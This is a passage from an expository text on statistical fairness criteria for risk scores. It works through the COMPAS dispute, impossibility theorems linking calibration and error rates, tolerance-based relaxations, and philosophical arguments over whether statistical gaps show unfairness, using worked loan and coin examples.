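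Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1–4 as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. ProPublica combined medium and high into a single "higher risk" category, because Northpointe's own guide noted that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. These are the counts for Black and white defendants, with reoffending as the positive class:

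| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended, among low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |

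In May 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been labelled low risk.

Northpointe argued in response that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates and should have compared how often people with the same label reoffended. The groups were close on that measure. Among defendants with the higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, so the gap was in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica had reported.

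ProPublica tested equalized odds, and Northpointe tested predictive parity. Their figures come from the same table, and both sets are correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that both sides were right, because they measured different things.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the original finding. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, as Northpointe preferred, the ratio of false positive rates rose from about two to three. ProPublica had also used a regression, a type of statistical model, to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. It found that, after these adjustments, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

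ProPublica also misinterpreted its likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratios were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that white defendants with a higher-risk label were more likely to reoffend, but its own table shows that Black defendants with the label reoffended more often. A likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change the estimated odds of reoffending, starting from the group's base rate. The label raised the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants, so it was more informative about white defendants.

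### Reanalyses of the Broward County data

ProPublica published its data, and researchers have reused it since. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used it to study Hispanic defendants, whom the original dispute had largely ignored. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) criticized how ProPublica had assembled its two-year datasets. Such errors can affect the two sides' figures differently. For example, if a dataset contains too many reoffenders, the base rates and the share of flagged people who reoffend will be too high, but the false positive rate may barely change because it is calculated only among people who did not reoffend.

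The regression result is more fragile because it depends on adjusting correctly for everything else that affects the score. Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct parts of it from public data. It finds that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. Once the analysis accounts for this, the score does not necessarily depend on race. The reconstruction also suggests that officials may often have calculated scores wrongly, which would be unfair to individuals even if the errors were spread evenly.

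In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use causal methods and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models of this type worsen a bias already present in the data. They also reject Northpointe's appeal to base rates, because the records show who was arrested, not who committed crimes. The formula was not available for either reanalysis, so the disagreement depends on assumptions about how to model it. The gap in false positive rates does not depend on those assumptions, but it can be interpreted in more than one way.

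### Why one cutoff produces unequal error rates

Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a perfectly calibrated score that takes three values. The bank approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 250 | Approve |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | Approve |
| 10% | 250 | 500 | Refuse |

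The base rates are still 60% and 40%. In A, the bank approves 750 people, of whom 575 repay and 175 default. In B, it approves 500, of whom 350 repay and 150 default. The true positive rates are 95.8% in A (575 of 600) and 87.5% in B (350 of 400), and the false positive rates are 43.8% and 25%. The bank violates equalized odds even though its estimates are accurate and it applies the same standard to everyone. It also violates predictive parity, since 76.7% of approved applicants repay in A and 70% in B, so a calibrated score guarantees neither criterion.

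The bank could equalize the true positive rates by approving about 333 of the applicants in B with a 10% chance of repaying, but about 300 of them would default. It could instead refuse 100 randomly chosen applicants in A who have a 50% chance of repaying, while approving everyone in B with the same chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, a term from economics. A double standard shows up at the margin, among the last people approved, but in this example they have a 50% chance of repaying in both groups. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is distributed in each group as well as on the bank's standard.

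The same problem arises in a medical example that raises no suspicion of unfair treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. If everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% is screened, as one recommendation advises, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans, because a larger share of Asian Americans is at risk. Equalizing the rates would mean testing some White people at lower risk while skipping some Asian people at higher risk.

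Groups with different risk distributions can still have equal error rates, as they do under the original loan classifier. If the bank knows only an applicant's group and the classifier's decision, the accurate estimates in A are 86% for approved applicants and 27% for refused ones. In B, they are 73% and 14%. Applying a 50% cutoff to these estimates in both groups reproduces the classifier's decisions, and therefore its equal error rates. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that for almost every set of smoothly distributed risks, the best single cutoff gives unequal false positive rates.

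In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk and imagined a judge who detains anyone whose risk is above 25%. The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates is to use cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text prints these figures in reverse, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter cutoff.) The judge would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If violent crime mostly hurts people in the offender's own community, the more lenient standard would mostly harm Black communities.

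This argument assumes that risk estimates are accurate and that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. Estimates based on arrest records may not be accurate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that mistakes can be more harmful for some groups. If detention did more harm to Black defendants, for example, separate cutoffs might be justified. The argument also doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased. A group's false positive rate can be high because its members face a lower cutoff or because more of them are at high risk, and the rate alone does not show which. The rate is also very sensitive to differences in risk. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that Black defendants in the COMPAS data have 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, but 2.9 times the false positive rate for predictions of violence (14.2% against 4.9%).

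Infra-marginality also weakens Hardt and colleagues' claim that equalized odds rewards better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured how often their estimates gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This happened 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so worse information about Black defendants did not cause their higher false positive rate. The researchers then deliberately made the estimates for Black defendants less accurate, which lowered that group's false positive rate. The two groups' rates became equal when the 76% had fallen to 57%, where random guessing would give 50%. Hardt and colleagues' claim still holds for perfect information, which would remove every error in both groups. With imperfect information, a developer may be able to satisfy a requirement of equal false positive rates by making predictions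 worse.

Changes in policing can have a similar effect. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 25%. If police then arrest another 100 Black people for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all and none reoffends, the rate falls to 20%, even though the same 100 people are still in jail.

Idaho lawmakers nevertheless considered a bill in 2019 that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, but it did not pass.

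### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Conversely, a score can be calibrated even if it was deliberately designed to exclude a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and, as in redlining, scores all applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each postcode repay at the same rate, the scores are calibrated.

In the loan example, suppose that 70% of applicants in a northern postcode repay and 30% of those in a southern postcode do, regardless of group. Group A has 750 applicants in the north and 250 in the south, and group B has the reverse, so the base rates are again 60% and 40%. The bank gives every northern applicant a score of 0.7 and every southern applicant a score of 0.3, and approves applicants who score at least 0.5.

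| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repay among those scored 0.7 | 525 of 750 (70%) | 175 of 250 (70%) |
| Repay among those scored 0.3 | 75 of 250 (30%) | 225 of 750 (30%) |
| Selection rate | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 525 of 600 (87.5%) | 175 of 400 (43.8%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, and the decisions satisfy predictive parity. Yet the bank refuses three-quarters of group B, including more than half of those in the group who would repay.

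Suppose the bank also has income data but has ignored it. With that data, it could identify the one in five southern applicants, in either group, who have a 90% chance of repaying. The other four in five have a 15% chance, so the southern average is still 30%. The bank is therefore refusing 150 people in B and 50 in A who are more likely to repay than the average northerner it approves. It loses money by refusing them, which suggests either carelessness or a motive other than profit.

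A score that used income would also be calibrated, so a calibration test cannot distinguish it from the crude score, which omits income. The gap in the crude score's true positive rates is a warning sign, but it isn't decisive, because a large gap would remain with income included. The rates would rise to 95% in A (570 of 600) and 77.5% in B (310 of 400).

The same thing can happen by accident. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to the age and body mass data of Asian patients, the estimated risks moved towards the group's average. The scores were still calibrated, but the share of these patients above the screening cutoff rose from 81% to 97%, which would mean many unnecessary tests. To find this kind of fault, a tester has to know what information the developer left out or measured badly, and check whether better data would change who gets approved or screened.

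## Why the criteria cannot all be met

The loan classifier satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity, and the postcode score does the reverse. As long as the groups' base rates differ and the bank approves some repayers and some defaulters, its decisions must fail at least one of the two tests.

### One equation links the rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with a single equation. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay, which is the figure that predictive parity compares. Out of N applicants, the bank approves p × TPR × N repayers and (1 − p) × FPR × N defaulters. Dividing the defaulters by the repayers must give (1 − PPV)/PPV, and solving for FPR gives

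FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, 480 approved applicants repay and 80 default, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 80/480, or about 0.167. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B it gives 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both results match the actual rate of 20%.

Suppose the bank wants approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups, so it raises B's PPV to A's 85.7% and keeps B's true positive rate at 80%. The equation then gives B a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.089, so the rate has to fall from 20% to about 8.9%, and the bank approves 53 defaulters instead of 120. Predictive parity now holds, but a defaulter in A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B. The bank cannot avoid this by keeping B's false positive rate at 20% and adjusting the true positive rate instead. With 120 approved defaulters,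 it would need 720 approved repayers to reach A's PPV, and B has only 400.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of repayment, which are 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to these odds. COMPAS could not have passed both sides' tests because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% and 39%.

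There is one way to pass both tests without perfect prediction. A very cautious bank might approve 300 of the 600 repayers in A, 200 of the 400 in B, and no defaulters. In both groups, its true positive rate is 50%, its false positive rate is zero and its PPV is 100%, so it passes both tests, but it refuses half the people who would have repaid.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

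1. Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
2. Balance for the negative class: people with the negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, 100 applicants who each score 0.7 have a total score of 70, and 70 of them repay. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of repayers. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

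(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x, the average score of defaulters, and y, the average score of repayers, to be the same in both groups. But x must equal 1.5 × (1 − y) in group A and 0.67 × (1 − y) in group B. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would not conflict.

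The calibrated score from the previous section, which takes the values 90%, 50% and 10%, illustrates the conflict. The average score for repayers is 78% in group A and 68% in group B, while the average for defaulters is 33% in A and 22% in B.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of the risk of being a carrier must be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or give non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

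If base rates are equal, the bank can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, equal to the shared base rate, but this would be useless for choosing borrowers. Whether a more informative score can meet them depends on the data. If applicants with identical data must get identical scores, deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete, which places it in a class of computationally hard problems.

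The theorem also concerns only average scores, so a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the previous section's example, a set of accurate estimates reproduced the loan classifier at a cutoff of 50%. Repayers average 0.74 in A and 0.61 in B, so the score violates balance, yet the decisions satisfy equalized odds. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, credit Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) with working out when a calibrated score can produce equal error rates. However, the bank cannot make its approvals satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

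### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. Under equalized odds, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

For the loan classifier, the gap in approval rates is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means that the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as it would if it chose at random.

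Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores. Sufficiency, the looser form of calibration, requires each score to imply the same chance of repayment in both groups. If both conditions hold, the two groups must repay at the same rate.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves all three pairwise conflicts between the criteria and identifies the exceptions. The last row of the table comes from Chouldechova's equation.

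| Pair of criteria | What it takes when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | A score that carries no information about the outcome |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | Impossible |
| Equalized odds and sufficiency | A score that separates the outcomes perfectly |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | A classifier with no false positives, or one with no true positives |

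Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency because it covers only the people who are approved, and it can be met alongside demographic parity. Suppose the bank approves 400 people in each group, and 360 of the 400 repay in both. The selection rates and PPVs are equal, but 240 of the 600 people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 40 of the 600 in B.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) examines what the first conflict in the table means in practice, using an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. In the example, one third of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time.

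| Option | Selection rate, experienced / young | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection and true positive rates | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |
| Equal selection and false positive rates | 35% / 35% | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate shows why only random selection meets all the criteria. For a fixed selection rate, each group's possible combinations of the two rates form a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The two groups' lines cross only where both rates equal the selection rate, which is the result of selecting at random.

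The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation, but its guidance does not explicitly mention error rates. An investigator who compares only selection rates may miss unequal error rates, or may find a difference in selection rates when error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore want investigators to check whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions. This is sensible, but it is hardest to do where people rely on selection rates, usually because they lack outcome data.

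### How large the conflict is

These theorems rule out meeting all the criteria exactly, but the violations can be too small to matter if base rates are nearly equal. In the table below, the loan classifier's error rates stay at 20% and only the base rates change.

| Base rates, A / B | Gap in selection rates | PPV, A / B | False positive rate B needs to match A's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 12 points | 85.7% / 72.7% | 8.9% |
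| 52.5% / 47.5% | 3 points | 81.6% / 78.4% | 16.4% |
| 51% / 49% | 1.2 points | 80.6% / 79.4% | 18.5% |
| 10% / 5% | 3 points | 30.8% / 17.4% | 9.5% |

With base rates of 51% and 49%, few people would object to the remaining gaps. But percentage points alone are a poor guide to the size of the conflict. A five-point difference in base rates matters little near 50%, but when the outcome is rare, as in the last row, it produces a gap in PPV as wide as the one in the original example. Comparing odds is a better guide, since the odds at a base rate of 10% are roughly double the odds at 5%.

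Smola and Smola show that a similar rule holds for calibrated scores. A weighted average of the two balance gaps equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's total error, x + (1 − y). The three-value score has a total error of 0.54 in A, so its balance gaps are 0.2 × 0.54, or about 0.11. With the same total error but base rates of 51% and 49%, the gaps would be only about 0.01. To reduce the gaps to 0.05 without changing the base rates, the bank would have to cut the score's total error by more than half.

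Reducing one gap can make a classifier much less accurate. The loan classifier misclassifies 20% of applicants. If the bank wants to shrink the gap in selection rates from 12 points to 4 while keeping error rates equal, another of Smola and Smola's results implies that the classifier must misclassify at least 40%.

### Allowing a margin

Testers always allow some tolerance, so the conflict may disappear if the criteria only have to be met approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only when base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. However, their formula defines "close" loosely. With a tolerance of 1%, it allows base rates to differ by about 10 percentage points without requiring good predictions. With a tolerance of 5%, it allows a difference of about 32 points, so it does not rule out an approximate solution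 for the loan example.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners have taken the impossibility results too literally. Using a grid of whole percentages, they counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV acceptable at different tolerances. Across all base rates, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many acceptable combinations as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

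They also derived a formula for comparing accuracy instead of PPV. If d is the gap in base rates and γ is the tolerance, which can be at most d/2, the share of all pairs of error rates that are acceptable is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a 20-point gap and a 5-point tolerance, that is 75%. But equal accuracy is much easier to achieve than equal PPV. The loan classifier achieves it with no tolerance, since it classifies 80% of applicants correctly in both groups.

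A bank may be unable to reach any of the acceptable combinations, even if there are many. If it uses the full 5-point tolerance to help B, raising B's true positive rate to 85% and lowering B's false positive rate to 15%, PPV is still 85.7% in A and 79.1% in B, a gap of 6.6 points. All three gaps fit within 5 points if the false positive rates fall to 15% in A and 10% in B, which gives PPVs of 88.9% and 85%. To achieve this, the bank needs better predictions for both groups, especially B.

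Bell and colleagues tested their idea on five real datasets. For each dataset, a program searched for a list of people to select that met all three tolerances and contained 30% false positives. On Taiwanese loan data, where default rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, such a list existed at every length they tried. For one Ukrainian school exam, none existed at any length, although the base rates differed by only 6.4 points (4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys). Shorter lists were generally easier to find, because a bank with few loans to give can choose only the applicants it is surest about.

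The program had access to everyone's outcome when it chose the lists. The experiment therefore shows that an acceptable selection exists, but not whether a model could find it using only the information available before the outcomes are known. If the program finds no acceptable selection, a model cannot find one either.

### Weakening a criterion or changing the base rates

Another approach is to replace calibration with a weaker condition, but most attempts fail. One proposal requires only that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same in both groups. This too conflicts with balanced scores, except in the two cases that Kleinberg and colleagues identified.

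Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a workable criterion called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend but nobody in it scores below 30%, the scores exaggerate the group's risk. They therefore violate Spanning, which can be checked without comparing the group with another.

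Spanning is compatible with equalized odds because it requires so little. If the bank gives a score of 0.8 to everyone the loan classifier approves and 0.2 to everyone it refuses, both base rates lie between the two scores and the error rates stay equal. But applicants with a score of 0.8 are still more likely to repay in A than in B, which calibration would rule out. A group meets the spanning criterion if one applicant has a score of 0 and another has a score of 1, whatever scores the rest receive. Nielsen and Stewart accept that the criterion is weak and present it as a necessary condition for fairness, to be combined with others.

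Penn and Patty question whether base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that a classifier will later judge them. A person complies if the cost of doing so is no more than r × (TPR − FPR), where r is the benefit of a favourable decision and TPR and FPR are the classifier's true and false positive rates. An institution can first equalize the error rates across two groups, then adjust r for each group until both comply at the same rate. The groups then have equal base rates, so equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict.

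The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. Suppose the cost of compliance follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but averages one unit higher in one of them. If TPR − FPR is 0.6, a favourable decision must be worth about 1.67 units more to members of the higher-cost group. Equal benefits can suffice when neither group's costs are consistently higher, although the institution may then have to discourage compliance to make the rates match. The method also cannot help when people do not choose the outcome, such as a disease, or when the outcome has already happened.

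### The Pokémon theorem

All of these results concern particular combinations of criteria. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair.

In its basic form, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of applicants a model approves. Suppose half of group A earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, while in group B one eighth earns nothing, three quarters earn $40,000 and one eighth earns $80,000. Both groups have the same average income, $40,000, and the same variance, so a tester who checks only these finds no difference. But a bank that lends to people earning over $50,000 would approve half of A and one eighth of B.

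The theorem generalises this example. It represents each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, where two groups share a point only if their data have exactly the same distribution. An arrow from one point to the other represents the difference between the groups, and each criterion measures that arrow along one direction. If every criterion on a finite list gives zero, the arrow is at right angles to all the directions on the list. If the groups differ at all, the arrow has some length, so measuring along the arrow itself gives a further criterion that is violated. This holds even when base rates are equal. Versions of the theorem for error rates and calibration compare other distributions in the same way.

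Checking more criteria still helps. The best ones measure the directions in which the combined data vary most, and the largest difference that could remain after checking them shrinks towards zero as their number grows. In census data on the incomes of men and women, the 12 best criteria left 10% of the squared distance between the groups, which is about a third of the distance itself. Reaching that level took only two criteria in the COMPAS data and 30 in data on white and non-white Californians. A simple checklist of feature averages was less thorough, since a statistical test could still tell the groups apart in all three datasets after the researchers matched them so that the average of every input feature was equal.

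The theorem shows that a finite list of criteria cannot prove two distributions identical. To conclude that such a list cannot certify fairness, one must also assume that any difference between the groups' data is potentially unfair. Smola and Smola build this assumption into their definitions by calling the remaining difference "residual unfairness". Suppose the data record what time of day people applied, and members of A tend to apply earlier. A criterion that compares application times is violated, even if the bank ignores those times and they are unrelated to repayment. Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the context. Someone who thinks fair lending means equal error rates at the bank's actual cutoff needs to make only two comparisons, and the theorem gives no reason to add a third.

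## Whether a statistical gap shows unfairness

The impossibility theorems show that most systems must fail some criterion, but not whether failing it is unfair. One way to test this is to look for a system that is clearly fair but violates the criterion. If one exists, the criterion is not necessary for fairness, and a gap alone does not prove that a system is unfair.

### People, coins and rooms

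In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes such a system. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other statistics differ:

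| Statistic | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share correct among predictions of heads | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share correct among predictions of tails | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
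| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria from the literature, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it satisfies because a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Yet nobody seems to have grounds for complaint, because the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person. No other method could be expected to predict better. The gaps arise because room B has more coins that are close to even, which is another instance of infra-marginality.

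Hedden's case is very improbable, though it only has to be possible for the argument to work. If a random draw split these 40 people into two rooms of 20, the chance that room A would get exactly these 20 coins is about 1 in 138 billion. With thousands of people, a random draw would give both rooms nearly the same mix of coins, and the gaps would almost vanish. A large gap between real groups is therefore good evidence that something other than chance separates them, though the cause may lie outside the algorithm.

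Hedden's conclusion also applies only to predictions. A fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision or reflect an unjust society, and the best remedy may then be to change something other than the prediction. He compares this to a city whose congestion charge is hard on poorer drivers. The city could keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes, rather than try to solve both problems with one policy.

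### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. In his example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, these numbers are reversed. When the teacher gives a B, the grade is correct 80% of the time in both sections.

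The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. A true A paper therefore gets a B 10% of the time in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% of the time in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, whose A paper got a B in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way. The general argument has three premises:

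1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody a reason for such a preference, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Long describes the grades as calibrated, but only the Bs are. By his figures, 90% of the As are correct in section 1 (18 of 20) and only 60% in section 2 (6 of 10). His argument does not depend on this error, and correcting it widens the gap. If 90% of As had to be correct in both sections, the teacher would give about 24 Bs in section 2, and nearly half of that section's true A papers would get a B.

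The argument depends on what counts as Filbert's risk. Of the students who got a B, 20% deserved better in each section, but of those who deserved an A, 10% got a B in one section and 40% in the other. Long uses the first figure because a teacher, like a judge or a lender, has to decide without knowing the truth. A defender of equalized odds can answer that the second figure measures how often the procedure fails people who deserved a good result. The first premise is also easier to accept for course sections than for race. Filbert would have written the same paper in section 1, but someone might have had a different life if they had been of another race. A later section covers the causal questions this raises.

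Long also objects to what equalizing the rates would require, using the example of a city that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. A false positive here is someone who gets the money and is not rearrested, and Black defendants again have the higher false positive rate if their base rate of rearrest is higher. To equalize the rates, the city would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants. Long concludes that equal false positive rates seem right for COMPAS only because the group with more false positives is also the disadvantaged one.

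On his account, a fair cutoff depends on the interests at stake. If a repaid loan does good worth g and a default does harm worth h, a bank should approve an applicant whose chance p of repaying satisfies

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h/(g + h)

If a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the cutoff for lending is a 50% chance of repayment. If it does three times as much harm, the cutoff is 75%. Separate cutoffs for different groups are justified if defaults are worse for one group, but not merely because base rates differ.

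This also explains why Long cares about calibration. If the same score means a lower risk for one group than for the other, as COMPAS scores do for women, a judge who uses one cutoff for both groups unknowingly applies a double standard.

### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's argument holds for coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning. Their reason is that a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend relies on what other people did, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin.

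Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of setting a driver's insurance premium. One model learns only from that driver's own record, while the other learns from many drivers and charges her more because people like her have accidents. They argue that using the second model is wrong in one respect, because it treats her as an example of a type and not as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh this wrong. An emergency doctor, for example, should use statistics about similar patients if doing so might save a life.

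Predictions based on other people's data therefore need a justification, usually that they do enough good overall. According to Viganò and colleagues, that may not be sufficient unless the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, and a criterion such as equalized odds might make it proportionate. They claim only that the coin example cannot rule out equalized odds as a requirement for predictions of this kind, not that they have shown it is required.

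Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a different example, in which a factory makes coins in batches. All the coins in a batch have the same bias, and each coin's label comes from tossing other coins in its batch. The labels depend on data from other coins, as a credit score depends on data from other borrowers, but the procedure seems just as fair. Fleisher adds that society could use these coins to hand out a scarce good that it had decided to distribute by lottery.

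This weakens the claim that the source of the data makes the difference. But people who share an age and a postcode still differ from one another, unlike coins in a batch, which are identical by design. A person can therefore object that the model has classed them with the wrong people. That objection is about how crude the prediction is, and someone in either demographic group could make it, so it does not directly support requiring equal error rates.

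### Whether fairness requires calibration

The coin example rules out every criterion except calibration as a general requirement of fairness, and calibration may not be one either. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case in which miscalibration is unfair and another in which it is not. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which by their definition usually involves a practice that leaves one group worse off.

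In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that scores films by how likely each user is to enjoy them. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so each should watch a film only if the chance of liking it is above 50%. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film scored, the best possible result. Bob gains less, unless his scores are always on the same side of 50% as the true chances.

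Equal error rates would not solve the problem, because some errors are worse than others. Men and women might watch equally many films they should have skipped, but watching a film with a 10% chance of pleasing makes the viewer 0.8 worse off on average, compared with 0.2 for a film with a 40% chance.

In the second case, a judge relies on a label of "high risk" or "low risk". The label uses separate cutoffs for men and women to make their error rates equal, so it cannot be calibrated if base rates differ. Loi and Heitz assign a harm of 1 to each prisoner whom the judge keeps in prison but who would not have reoffended, and 0 to everyone else. The average harm among people who would not reoffend is then the same for men and women, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate.

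That conclusion depends on which people the average includes. If 60% of men and 40% of women would reoffend and the false positive rate is 20% for both, the judge wrongly detains 8% of all the men and 12% of all the women.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, draws a similar conclusion from ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants of each sex.

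| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Truly qualified among those judged qualified | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

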